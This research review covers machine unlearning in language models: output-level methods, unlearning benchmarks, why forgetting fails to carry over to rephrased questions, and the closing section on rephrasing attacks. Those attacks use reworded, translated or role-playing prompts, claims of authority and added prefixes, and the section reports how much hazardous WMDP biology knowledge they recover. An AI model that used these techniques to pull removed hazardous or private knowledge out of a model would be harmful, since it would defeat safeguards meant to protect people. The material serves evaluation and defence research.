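# Unlearning concepts inside language models and agents, and recovering them by rephrasing the prompt

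## What does it mean to make a language model unlearn a concept?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. That knowledge may be a person's address, the wording of a novel, or everything the model holds about one subject. Most methods use a short round of extra training to change the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in the original training, so that the model is less likely to produce the unwanted material. The idea comes from older work on classifiers, and researchers began applying it to language models in earnest around 2022.

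### How a model answers a question about Stephen King

An example is the question "Who wrote The Shining?", whose answer is "Stephen King". The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Here the tokens are roughly "Who", "wrote", "The", "Shining" and "?". The model then looks up a stored vector for each token, called the token embedding. The embedding for "Shining" is the same in every text.

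The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, used in many unlearning experiments, has 32. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector at each position after each layer is called a hidden state.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how a model gets from the subject of a question to the answer. Early MLPs add many of the subject's attributes to the hidden state at its last token ("Shining"). Information about the relation ("wrote") moves to the last position, where the model makes its prediction. Attention heads at that position then extract the matching attribute from the enriched subject. Where this happens varies between model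 families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLPs at the subject's last token. A method that edits one fixed place in the network may therefore not carry over from one model to another.

After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at the final position into a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities:

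$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

If the software picks "Stephen", it appends the token to the text and runs the model again for the next one. The probability of a whole answer $a$ to a question $q$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities, $P(a \mid q) = \prod_i P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$. If "Stephen" has a probability of 0.90 and "King" after it has 0.99, the answer has a probability of about 0.89. Output-level unlearning, the most common kind, trains the model to change probabilities like this one.

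Researchers use the word "embedding" for three different vectors. A token embedding belongs to an entry in the vocabulary and ignores context. A hidden state, sometimes also called an embedding, belongs to one position in one text at one layer. A sentence embedding is a single vector for the meaning of a whole stretch of text, usually made by a separate encoder. "Who wrote The Shining?" and "Name the author of The Shining" should have sentence embeddings that are close together, even though they share few tokens. Search systems rely on this closeness, including the memory store that Lin, Xu and colleagues attached to their test models in *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026).

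### The goal, and who wants it

The forget set $D_f$ is the part of the training data $D$ to remove, and the retain set $D_r$ is the material whose knowledge must survive, in the simplest case the rest of $D$. Training the same kind of model on $D_r$ alone gives a retain-only model, which shows what a model is like when it really lacks the knowledge. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the strict version of the goal, which requires the unlearned weights to have the same distribution, over the randomness of training, as weights retrained on $D_r$. Agreement on a finite list of prompts is not enough. Practical work has a weaker goal, which *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) usually states as bringing the unlearned model's output distribution as close as possible to that of the retain-only model.

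Unlearning should therefore lower the probability of the correct answer to the level of a retain-only model, not to zero. A retain-only model has no training data about the forgotten author, but it will still guess the author's genre and will sometimes be right. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, use the term over-unlearning for pushing the probability far below that level. An abnormally high loss on a passage can reveal that the passage was once in the training data.

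The oldest motive for unlearning is privacy. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite two laws in *K-Bench*, Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the California Delete Act, which both require operators to erase personal data on request. Another motive is copyright, and Xu and colleagues point to the newspapers that have sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using their articles. A third is safety. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users find ways around refusals. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that an attacker who got past the refusals would have little use for a model that lacked the hazardous knowledge.

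These motives call for different degrees of removal. A publisher may be content if the model stops reproducing its text, while a patient may need no one to be able to tell that their medical record was ever in the training data. Ren and colleagues similarly distinguish removal, which data protection law may require, from suppression of the output, which may be enough for filtering harmful content.

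Retraining on $D_r$ would in principle satisfy everyone, but a full training run is far too expensive to repeat for each new request. Lee and colleagues give the example of two people who ask for deletion 31 days apart under a rule that allows 30 days for each, so the developer cannot batch the requests and would have to retrain twice. Often, nobody knows which documents to leave out either.

### A text, a fact and a concept

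Deleting a text means the model no longer reproduces a passage, such as the opening page of *The Shining*. Deleting a fact means it no longer connects the novel with its author, however the prompt is worded. Deleting the concept "Stephen King" means deleting every fact the model holds about him.

*Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2025) makes this last idea precise. It writes each fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (*The Shining*, author, Stephen King), and defines a concept as the set of all triplets that contain the target entity. After unlearning, the model should not name the entity when given the facts, or supply the facts when given the entity. If the entity is Stephen King, the model should not answer "Stephen King" when asked who wrote *The Shining*, or name *The Shining*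 when asked what King wrote. The definition leaves out know-how, such as how to carry out a procedure, which is part of what unlearning for safety is meant to remove.

Unlearning a concept should also leave neighbour knowledge intact, meaning facts that are close to the concept but not part of it. In the example from *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024), a model that has unlearned Stephen King should not be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

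Researchers disagree about whether anyone needs to delete a concept this famous. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) doubt that it makes sense to forget people who appear throughout the training data, and expect deletion requests to come from private individuals mentioned in a handful of documents. Jin and colleagues chose famous people deliberately, because models reliably hold knowledge about them without extra training. Famous and invented subjects each have a drawback. Building a retain-only model for Stephen King requires finding and removing every document that mentions him. Building one for an invented author is easy, but the model that has to unlearn the author has learned about them only from a brief round of training on a few questions, which is a poor stand-in for knowledge built up from thousands of documents.

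### The main output-level methods

Ordinary training minimises the loss $-\log P_\theta(a \mid q)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, and so makes the correct answer more probable. Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, proposed simply reversing the sign on the text to forget. This is gradient ascent, and it minimises

$$L_{GA}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(q,a)\sim D_f}\left[\log P_\theta(a \mid q)\right]$$

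For example, suppose the model has produced "Stephen", and the next token can only be "King", with probability $p = 0.90$, or one other surname. The probability depends only on the gap $m$ between their scores, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. One step of size 1, applied directly to the scores, lowers the score of "King" by $1-p$ and raises the other by the same amount, so the gap shrinks by $2(1-p)$.

| Step | Score gap $m$ | Probability of "King" |
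|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.09 | 0.75 |
| 6 | −0.13 | 0.47 |
| 8 | −2.73 | 0.06 |
| 10 | −6.59 | 0.001 |

Progress is slow while the model is confident and then becomes very fast. After step 10, "King" has almost vanished, but each further step still subtracts almost 2 from the gap, and the loss has no lower limit at which training would stop. A real training step also changes weights that many other answers depend on, so continuing to train damages those answers too.

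Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result of gradient ascent catastrophic collapse. In their smallest test, the method reached its best forgetting score at the sixth step and then got much worse. Maini and colleagues print an answer from a model trained with a closely related method. The answer starts as a sentence about a book series and ends in "running running running".

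The usual first fix is to add a retain term to the loss, giving $L = L_{GA} + \lambda L_R$, where $\lambda$ sets the term's weight. $L_R$ is either the ordinary training loss on the retain set or a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions there. This helps protect other knowledge, but training can still raise the loss on the forget set without limit.

Another approach gives the model something to say in place of the deleted answer. Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced DPO as a way to train models on human preferences without reinforcement learning. Each example contains a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ to the same prompt $x$, and the loss compares the current model $\pi_\theta$ with a frozen copy of the original, $\pi_{ref}$:

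$$L_{DPO} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, and $\beta$ controls how strongly departures from the original model count. For unlearning, the rejected response is the true one and the preferred response is a substitute. Jin and colleagues had the model invent false descriptions of the target to use as substitutes. This rewards the model for making things up, and they found that it hurt factual accuracy on other subjects.

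Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed, keeps only the rejected half:

$$L_{NPO} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}\right)\right]$$

Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied, for each example, by a weight

$$W = \frac{2\pi_\theta^\beta}{\pi_\theta^\beta + \pi_{ref}^\beta}$$

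The weight equals 1 at the start and falls towards 0 as the answer becomes less likely, which shrinks the updates in a way that gradient ascent does not. At the probability that "King" has after step 10 above, $\beta = 1$ gives a weight of about 0.003. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Lee and colleagues used, the weight is still about 0.69 at that probability, and it nears zero only when the probability of the whole answer has dropped by many orders of magnitude. Long answers reach that point quickly because their probability is a product over many tokens. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. For a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from the starting parameters grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

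Refusal tuning is the plainest of the four. It is ordinary training on new answers: the developer pairs each question in the forget set with a reply such as "I do not know the answer" and mixes in retain data,

$$L_{refuse} = L(D_r) + L(D_f^{idk})$$

where $D_f^{idk}$ is the forget set with its answers replaced. This loss contains no term for the true answer. "Stephen" becomes less likely as the first word only because the refusal takes up the probability, and nothing in the loss acts on the link from "Stephen" to "King". Ren and colleagues accordingly class refusal tuning as suppression, and gradient ascent and NPO as methods that aim at removal, although the label describes the aim and says little about the result.

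All four losses use the probability of particular strings of text. Representation-level unlearning, which targets hidden states or embeddings, is the main alternative.

### Benchmarks and Forget Quality

Researchers compare methods mainly on four public tests.

- TOFU consists of 200 fictitious authors with 20 question-answer pairs each, which the model first learns, and the task is then to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. It scores Forget Quality, a statistical comparison with a retain-only model, and model utility, which combines results on the retained authors, real authors and general facts.
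- RWKU takes 200 famous people as targets and supplies neither a forget set nor a retain set to train on. It scores how much of the correct answer the model still gives to questions about the target, how well it answers questions about neighbours, and its general abilities.
- MUSE uses the Harry Potter books and BBC news articles. It scores verbatim recall, knowledge, signs that the text was in the training data, and retained knowledge, and tracks how results change with larger forget sets and successive requests.
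- WMDP has several thousand four-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. It scores accuracy, which should fall towards the 25% of pure guessing while results on general tests hold up.

RWKU's results show that the output-level methods behave differently on the same task. The figures below are for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, trained to forget one person at a time with all its weights allowed to change. The score is ROUGE-L recall, roughly the percentage of the correct answer's words that appear in the same order in the model's answer.

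| Method | Questions about the target (lower is better) | Questions about neighbours (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 76.4 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 31.6 | 73.6 |
| NPO | 21.0 | 69.9 |
| DPO | 38.5 | 51.3 |
| Refusal tuning | 13.4 | 45.6 |

Refusal tuning looks best on the target and worst on the neighbours, presumably because a model that learns to decline questions about King also declines many questions about related subjects. Word overlap, which ROUGE measures, is only a rough guide, though. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) trained 30 models with a set of TOFU facts and 30 without, and checked how well ROUGE separated the two groups. It scored 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

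Forget Quality avoids reading the model's written answer at all. It starts from the Truth Ratio, which Maini and colleagues compute for each question in the forget set:

$$R = \frac{\text{average probability of several wrong answers}}{\text{probability of a paraphrased correct answer}}$$

Both probabilities are adjusted for answer length. For example, one TOFU question asks what genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro writes in. The correct answer is historical fiction, and one of the wrong answers is "romance". A model that has learned the fact gives a low ratio, and one that never learned it usually gives a higher one. The evaluator compares the ratios from the unlearned model with those from the retain-only model using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Forget Quality is the test's p-value. A value near 1 means the test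 detects no difference between the models, and Zhang and colleagues treat anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. Maini and colleagues obtained a value of about $2 \times 10^{-19}$ for a model that had learned all the invented authors.

Forget Quality compares the unlearned model with a retain-only model, so the score falls if the model forgets too much as well as too little. This is why gradient ascent can reach a good score and then lose it as training continues. When Zhang and colleagues tested methods on forgetting 10% of the authors, only NPO with a retain term scored above 0.05 while keeping most of the model's utility. But a p-value above 0.05 means only that the test did not detect a difference, which is weaker than evidence that there is none, and the test detects differences less easily on small samples. Two authors supply 40 questions and twenty supply 400, so the smaller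 task is easier to pass for statistical reasons alone.

Yu and colleagues object that a model which merely refuses to answer earns a high Forget Quality. That criticism fits scores based on the written answer better than it fits Forget Quality, which uses the Truth Ratio. The Truth Ratio compares probabilities whether or not the model would refuse, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests, models trained to say "I don't know" failed to reach a Forget Quality of 0.05 when the task was to forget 5% or 10% of the authors. The formula has a more serious gap, because Maini and colleagues paraphrase the answer but leave the question in the wording used in training.

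## Why can a model forget one wording of a fact and still know another?

Output-level unlearning trains on particular strings of text, but the same fact can appear in many strings. After training on "When was Stephen King born?", a model may decline to answer that question and still complete the sentence "Stephen King was born in the year", or pick 1947 from a list of four years. Ye, Zhang and Wu call this form-dependent bias in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025). The success of unlearning depends heavily on the form of the training examples and often fails to carry over to other expressions of the same knowledge. They measure the bias by how far the probability of the correct answer falls in each format. A method without the bias would lower that probability by a large and similar amount in all of them.

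Researchers describe two ways that unlearning can fail to carry over to another wording. In cross-task transfer failure, forgetting weakens as the test format moves away from the format of the training examples. Refusal tuning, for instance, trains on question-answer pairs, and its effect shrinks when the test is a sentence with a blank to fill. In unseen-token generalization failure, the correct answer consists of tokens whose probability the training never lowered. Gradient ascent may suppress "1947" in texts about Stephen King, but a multiple-choice test only requires the model to produce "A", which the training didn't make less likely.

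A user needs no skill to exploit either pattern. Ye and colleagues assume the user types simple questions in various formats and sees only the replies.

### How forgetting spreads from one text to another

At each position in a training text, gradient ascent directly lowers the score of the correct next token. In every other text, scores change only because the same weights produce them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, use an existing formula for this indirect effect. One training step on text $u$, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the log-probability of another text $o$ by roughly

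$$\Delta \log \pi(o) \approx -\eta\, A(o)\, K(o,u)\, G(u)$$

$G(u)$ describes how the loss pushes the scores on the training text $u$. $K(o,u)$ measures how much a weight change that moves the scores on $u$ also moves the scores on $o$. $A(o)$ accounts for the constraint that probabilities must add up to 1.

Li and colleagues apply the formula to different answers to one question, but the approximation also holds for different questions. If $K$ is large between the training text and a close paraphrase, but small between the training text and a multiple-choice item, the model forgets the answer when asked the paraphrase but still knows it when given the multiple-choice item. Spelling can have a similar effect, because "King" and the separate letters "K", "i", "n", "g" are different vocabulary entries with different scores, and changing one score need not change the others much. Neither paper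 measured $K$ across question formats, so this explains how the bias could arise, but not how much of it arises this way.

### The ORT benchmark

To see how common the bias is, Ye and colleagues built a benchmark called ORT, for Out-of-Distribution Robustness Test. It takes the 200 famous people of RWKU and tests each in four formats:

- a plain question
- a sentence with a blank to fill
- a multiple-choice question, which the model answers with a letter
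- a plain question that the model must answer one character at a time.

A language model converted the fill-in sentences into multiple-choice items and the plain questions into spelled-out ones. Each pair therefore tests the same facts, so comparisons within a pair are much cleaner than comparisons across pairs, such as between plain questions and fill-in sentences.

The experiments used Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, with one person unlearned at a time and results averaged over the first 100 people. Gradient ascent and NPO used ordinary prose about the person as training data. Refusal tuning and DPO used question-answer pairs, with a refusal as DPO's preferred response.

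The score is the probability of the correct answer, in percent. On plain questions about the forgotten people, Llama3 scored 46.06 before unlearning and 26.50 after gradient ascent, a relative fall of

$$\frac{46.06 - 26.50}{46.06} = 42.5\%$$

The table shows these falls for Llama3, in percent. Each cell lists the fall on the forget set first, then the fall on the retain set. Good unlearning would produce a large fall on the forget set and a small one on the retain set.

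| Method | Plain question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42 / 8 | 49 / 21 | 20 / 8 | 15 / 4 |
| NPO | 47 / 6 | 53 / 21 | 20 / 7 | 17 / 5 |
| Refusal tuning | 58 / 48 | 34 / 29 | 6 / 5 | 19 / 14 |
| DPO | 49 / 33 | 27 / 20 | 4 / 1 | 12 / 6 |

Refusal tuning has the largest fall on plain questions (58%) but almost none on multiple choice (6%). It also cut the probability of correct answers to plain questions in the retain set by 48%, so most of the 58% has little to do with the person the model was meant to forget. The model seems to have learned to decline questions in a certain format. General benchmarks fit this reading. Refusal tuning and DPO barely changed results on MMLU and TruthfulQA, which are multiple-choice tests, but clearly lowered them on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer. Checking for side effects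 with multiple-choice tests alone would have missed this damage.

For gradient ascent, the bias remains after subtracting the fall on the retain set from the fall on the forget set. The difference is 34 points on plain questions and 10 points on the same questions spelled out.

A model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. If each question has four options, a model that knew nothing would still average about 25%, so Llama3's starting score of 71.48 could fall by at most 65%. Gradient ascent lowers the score by 20%, which is about 31% of the way down to guessing and so closer to its 49% drop on fill-in sentences. Refusal tuning goes only about 9% of the way. Spelled-out answers have no comparable floor, so they are better evidence against gradient ascent.

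On Mistral, gradient ascent lowered fill-in answers by 41% and multiple-choice answers by only 3%, a gap much too wide for guessing to explain. NPO cut spelled-out answers about the forgotten people from 27.4 to 5.6, but it also cut those on the retain set from 26.8 to 7.6. Mistral had largely lost the ability to spell out answers about anyone. Ye and colleagues rightly attribute the drop to general damage, so NPO's result is not a real exception to the bias.

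In ORT, changing the format of the question changed how much the model appeared to have forgotten, with the model, the method and the facts held constant, so the format had a causal effect. Ye and colleagues' explanation, that the answer contains tokens unseen in training, is less certain, because a multiple-choice item also prints the correct answer in the prompt, and recognising an answer may be easier than recalling it. ORT also does not isolate the effect of the training format, since the methods that trained on prose used different losses from the methods that trained on questions.

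### Two sets of questions about the same claims

Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, ran a more direct test. They extracted claims from scientific papers, wrote several questions about each claim, and split the questions into two sets. They then used one set to train a model to unlearn the claims, and tested the model on both. If the training removed the claims, scores should fall on both sets.

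In a test of OLMo-3-7B on 170 computer science claims, gradient ascent with a retain term cut the rate of exact answers from 94.2% to 58.2% on the set used for training, but only from 89.2% to 88.2% on the other set.

After this training, the model got 68 of 101 true/false questions wrong in the first set and none of 101 wrong in the second. A model that had lost the claims would guess and get about half wrong in both sets. Getting two-thirds wrong in the first set suggests that the training lowered the probability of a particular word, "True" or "False", in particular contexts but did not remove the claims.

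The reverse experiment gave less consistent results. When Paul and colleagues trained on the second set by adjusting only small add-on matrices, exact answers fell by 6 points on that set and 16 on the first. When they adjusted all the weights, exact answers fell by 35 points on the second set and 2 on the first. Forgetting can evidently carry over from one set to the other, but a developer could not rely on it.

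Some of the clearest carry-over of forgetting came with general damage to the model. On medical claims, NPO with a retain term cut Llama3's rate of exact answers from 71.9% to 26.7% on the trained set and from 56.5% to 15.4% on the other set. The model's MMLU score also fell, from 64.7 to 47.3. Its scores on the retain questions rose, presumably because the training included them, so those scores didn't reflect the damage.

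Paul and colleagues also noticed that claims from papers with few citations were more likely to fade from both sets. They suggest that a model stores a much-discussed claim in many overlapping ways, and that a narrow round of training changes only some of them. This is plausible, and would mean that Stephen King is harder for a model to forget than an obscure novelist. But the evidence is a correlation, and it uses citations as a proxy for how often a claim appeared in the training data.

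A test in a single format can also hide differences between unlearning methods. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) reports that methods with the same multiple-choice score on WMDP can differ significantly when the model has to answer in its own words.

### Where the lost probability goes

The wording of the answer matters as well as the wording of the question. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so when training makes one answer less likely, others must become more likely. In what Li and colleagues call the squeezing effect, the probability moves mostly to answers that were already likely, which are often rewordings of the suppressed answer.

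Suppose a model can begin a reply about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, one of TOFU's invented authors, with "Hsiao" (probability 0.90), "She" (0.08), or "I", as in "I do not know" (0.02). Gradient ascent on the loss for "Hsiao" raises the score of each competing token in proportion to its current probability. After ten steps of size 1, applied directly to the scores, "Hsiao" has fallen to 0.01, "She" has risen to 0.98, and "I" has fallen to 0.01.

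Li and colleagues saw this when they asked a model which language an author writes in. Before unlearning, the model answered in a full sentence that she writes in English to reach a global audience. After unlearning with NPO, it replied, "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the original sentence had dropped from 0.98 to 0.06 and the word-overlap score from 1.00 to 0.20, so by both measures the unlearning had succeeded, even though the model still named the language.

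They then sampled answers from the original model, grouped them by probability, and tracked each group's probability during training. Gradient ascent and NPO both made the most probable group even more likely at first. A second language model, used as a judge, rated the answers in that group closest in meaning to the originals. Under gradient ascent, the group's probability later collapsed as the whole model degraded, while under NPO it stayed high.

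This is better evidence of cause than a comparison of finished models, because Li and colleagues tracked where the probability went as the model unlearned. They also intervened by adding the model's own likely answers to the forget set. With an eight-billion-parameter model and 5% of TOFU's authors to forget, their method's forgetting score was 0.53, compared with 0.49 for NPO and 0.57 for a model trained only on the retained data. The improvement over NPO is modest. The squeezing effect also concerns rival answers to the same question, so it does not explain why the original answer survives under a different question.

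Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, offer a similar account with weaker support. They found that unlearned models still gave reworded answers an average probability of between 9% and 17%, and took this as a sign that the knowledge remained. They give no figure for a retain-only model on this measure, but in a related test their retain-only model gave about 15% to the correct answers to questions about the same authors, without having trained on them. If the two measures are comparable, much of the probability they found could come from guessing.

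### Key words in the prompt

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, looked at the prompt instead. They propose that unlearning works by turning the model's attention away from the key words in a question. "Attention" has its everyday meaning here, since they did not examine the attention layers. They measured the influence of each token $x_i$ in a prompt $x$ by deleting it and checking how far the average log-probability of the answer $y$ fell:

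$$C(x_i, y) = LP(x, y) - LP(x \setminus \{x_i\}, y)$$

The tokens with the largest positive values are the key words. The model counts as having kept its focus if the overlap between the key words before and after unlearning is above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, if the key words were "Harry" and "Potter" before and only "Harry" after, the overlap is 0.71, which is enough.

Across six methods, three models and three datasets, unlearned models kept their focus more often on questions they could still answer. On news articles, they kept it for about 70% of remembered answers and 35% of forgotten ones. The gap was smaller for the Harry Potter books (50% and 28%) and slight for WMDP (24% and 18%).

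The account, if right, fits well with form-dependent bias. Unlearning would break the link between certain cue words and the answer, but a question with other cues could still elicit it. However, these figures are correlations and have a simpler reading. Zhang and colleagues calculated the key words for whatever answer the model gave. A model that has forgotten gives a different answer, which different words in the prompt may well support, so the change of focus could result from the forgetting. They also set their thresholds with a search that compared correct and incorrect cases, which would tend to widen the gap.

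In their second experiment, they left the weights unchanged and altered the prompts to draw the model's focus back to the original key words. This recovered roughly a third to a half of the lost answers, depending on the dataset, so those answers were still in the model. It is harder to say whether lost focus was why they had gone missing, because the experiment did not include a comparison with prompts that stressed irrelevant words. Recovery was also highest on WMDP, where focus had changed least. This is the opposite of what the account predicts, although lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions may have inflated the WMDP figure.

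### Changing the training questions

Ye and colleagues conclude that unlearning should act on the concept that all the forms share, and propose an edit to the model's weights called Rank-One Concept Redirection. The problem may also be that the training examples were too narrow. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* by keeping the method fixed and changing the examples.

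One experiment used a three-billion-parameter Llama model and 25 facts about the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. One version of the training data had only direct questions, which name the shuttle and ask for the fact. A fuller version added reversed questions, which give the fact and ask for the shuttle, and a more varied retain set. A fact counted as forgotten only if no rewording of the question recovered it.

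| Method | Facts still known from reversed questions, after narrow training | After fuller training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 8% | 0% |
| NPO | 92% | 0% |
| PDU | 92% | 24% |
| RMU | 100% | 96% |

PDU is an output-level method that treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem. RMU is a representation-level method that pushes hidden states on the forget set in a random direction.

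Changing the training data made a very large difference for NPO and PDU, which is the strongest evidence here that narrow examples cause narrow forgetting. The reversed questions are the most likely reason, although the retain set also changed. Some of the benefit extended to indirect questions, which identify the accident without naming the shuttle and were in the test but in neither version of the training data. Across direct and indirect questions, the share of facts that survived NPO fell from 28% to 12%, or three facts out of 25. This result, from a small model, shows that output-level methods need not fail as badly as ORT suggests, although some knowledge still survives.

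Gradient ascent did well on reversed questions even after narrow training, but it also cut average accuracy on the retain questions from 51% to 24%. Much of the lost knowledge resembled the forget set only on the surface. Accuracy fell from 36% to 6% on unrelated questions built from the same templates, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres, and from 70% to 42% on questions that merely shared a word, such as the depth of the ocean trench called Challenger Deep. Training that relies on wording can therefore leave a model able to answer rephrased questions about the target fact while also damaging its knowledge of unrelated facts.

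RMU's results complicate the case for targeting representations. RMU acts on hidden states, yet after the fuller training the model could still answer 96% of the reversed questions. Peleg and colleagues found that after narrow training, the model reacted to every capitalised "Challenger", whatever the subject, but not to "challenger" in lower case.

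## How much have rephrasing attacks recovered?

A rephrasing attack is an attempt to get deleted knowledge out of a model by changing the prompt, without access to its weights. Published recovery rates range from almost nothing to more than 80% of the questions asked. The rates vary partly because unlearning methods differ, and partly because researchers score answers differently and don't all check how a model that never had the knowledge would have answered.

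### Kinds of attack

In the simplest design, researchers reword each question in advance and ask it once, regardless of the model's reply. *SAUL* (2026) does this on TOFU, requiring each new question to change the words and sentence structure without adding or removing information. Other studies reword more freely, for example by turning the question into a conversation or a poem. Some ask indirectly. For example, "Who wrote the novel set in the Overlook Hotel?" tests the same knowledge as "Who wrote The Shining?", but the model must first identify the novel.

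Translating a question changes almost every token but keeps its meaning. Another approach, used in the ORT benchmark, is to keep the question and change the format of the answer the model has to produce.

In an adaptive attack, a second language model writes the prompts. A judge, usually another language model, scores how much of the deleted answer each reply contains, and the second model revises the prompts that score low. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack of this kind, and *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) adapts it. Their prompts do much more than reword the question. Some give the target model a role to play, claim special authority or imitate the developer's instructions.

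Two other studies keep the question unchanged and add text around it. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested this as one of several fixed prompt designs. (This is not the Jang who proposed gradient ascent.) Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, used a search algorithm to find the text to add. The search requires access to the model's weights, so it only partly fits the definition of a rephrasing attack, although anyone could type the finished prompt.

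The studies also differ in what they assume about the questioner.

| Study | What the questioner sees | What the questioner knows |
|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | Replies, and the model's scores for the answer options | Which dataset the developer used for unlearning |
| Rybak and colleagues | Replies or option probabilities, and a leakage score | The question and the correct answer |
| Gupta and colleagues | Replies, and a judge's score based on the correct answer | The question |
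| Yuan and colleagues | The weights of the original or the unlearned model, during the search | Anything from the exact test questions to nothing about the target |

Whoever runs an adaptive attack needs the correct answer to tell when it has succeeded. A person checking whether a model still holds their own address has that answer, but a stranger looking for the address does not. These attacks are therefore better for testing whether knowledge is still in the model than for testing whether an outsider could extract it.

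### What counts as recovery

A recovery rate means little without two reference points: the score of the model before unlearning, and the score of a retain-only model on the same prompts. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, combine the two in a measure of the access that remains:

$$R = \frac{s_U - s_O}{s_B - s_O}$$

Here $s_U$ is the unlearned model's score, $s_O$ is the retain-only model's, and $s_B$ is the model's score before unlearning. $R$ is 0 if the unlearned model does no better than one that never learned the facts, and 1 if it does as well as it did before unlearning. Skow and colleagues use the average probability of the correct answer as the score, but the formula works with other scores too.

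Suppose an attack gets correct answers to 60% of questions about an invented novelist. The model got 90% right before unlearning, and a retain-only model gets 30% by guessing from the novelist's name and country. The remaining access is then

$$R = \frac{60 - 30}{90 - 30} = 50\%$$

Without the retain-only model, all of the 60% would look like recovered knowledge.

None of the four attack studies in the table above reports attacking a retain-only model. For multiple-choice tests, at least, the 25% accuracy expected from guessing is a rough substitute for that baseline.

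### Eight methods on multiple-choice questions

Jang and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on WMDP's biology questions and ten altered versions of them, using models from the Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3 families. Seven of the methods withstood the alterations. The table shows accuracy in percent for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. The third column gives each method's accuracy on the altered version that was most successful against it, and the last column gives accuracy on tinyMMLU, a set of 100 general questions.

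| Method | Original questions | Best of ten altered versions | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 32.5 | 54.7 | 58.1 |
| PB&J | 32.3 | 35.2 | 61.2 |
| RR | 32.4 | 32.7 | 58.5 |
| RMU | 27.3 | 29.9 | 53.3 |
| RMU+LAT | 30.0 | 31.7 | 50.1 |
| TAR | 27.1 | 31.0 | 49.6 |
| GradDiff | 27.4 | 28.8 | 45.6 |
| RepNoise | 25.3 | 26.8 | 37.2 |

GradDiff is gradient ascent with a retain term. RMU, RMU+LAT, RR and RepNoise act on hidden states. Picking the best of ten versions favours the attacker, because some versions will score higher by luck, but even so, only the score for ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) changed much.

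On Zephyr, ELM had cut accuracy from 66.5% to about 30%, and one way of altering the prompt raised it to 57.3%. If a model with no knowledge scores 25%, Zephyr kept 12% of its original accuracy above that level after ELM, and the altered prompt raised this share to 78%. The same alteration increased accuracy on every ELM model in the study. Mistral rose from 29% to 47%, and several versions of Llama 3 rose from about 33% to between 54% and 59%.

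The alteration put unrelated text in a particular language in front of an unchanged question, so it was not a rewording. Rewordings and translations mostly left the Zephyr model between 28% and 33%. Translating the question into that same language gave about 29%, so the language alone does not explain the effect. ELM's suppression seems to have depended on something about how the prompt begins, but Jang and colleagues leave open what that is. Rewording did have a clear effect in at least one case, where presenting the questions as a conversation raised one ELM version of Llama 3 from 34% to 44%.

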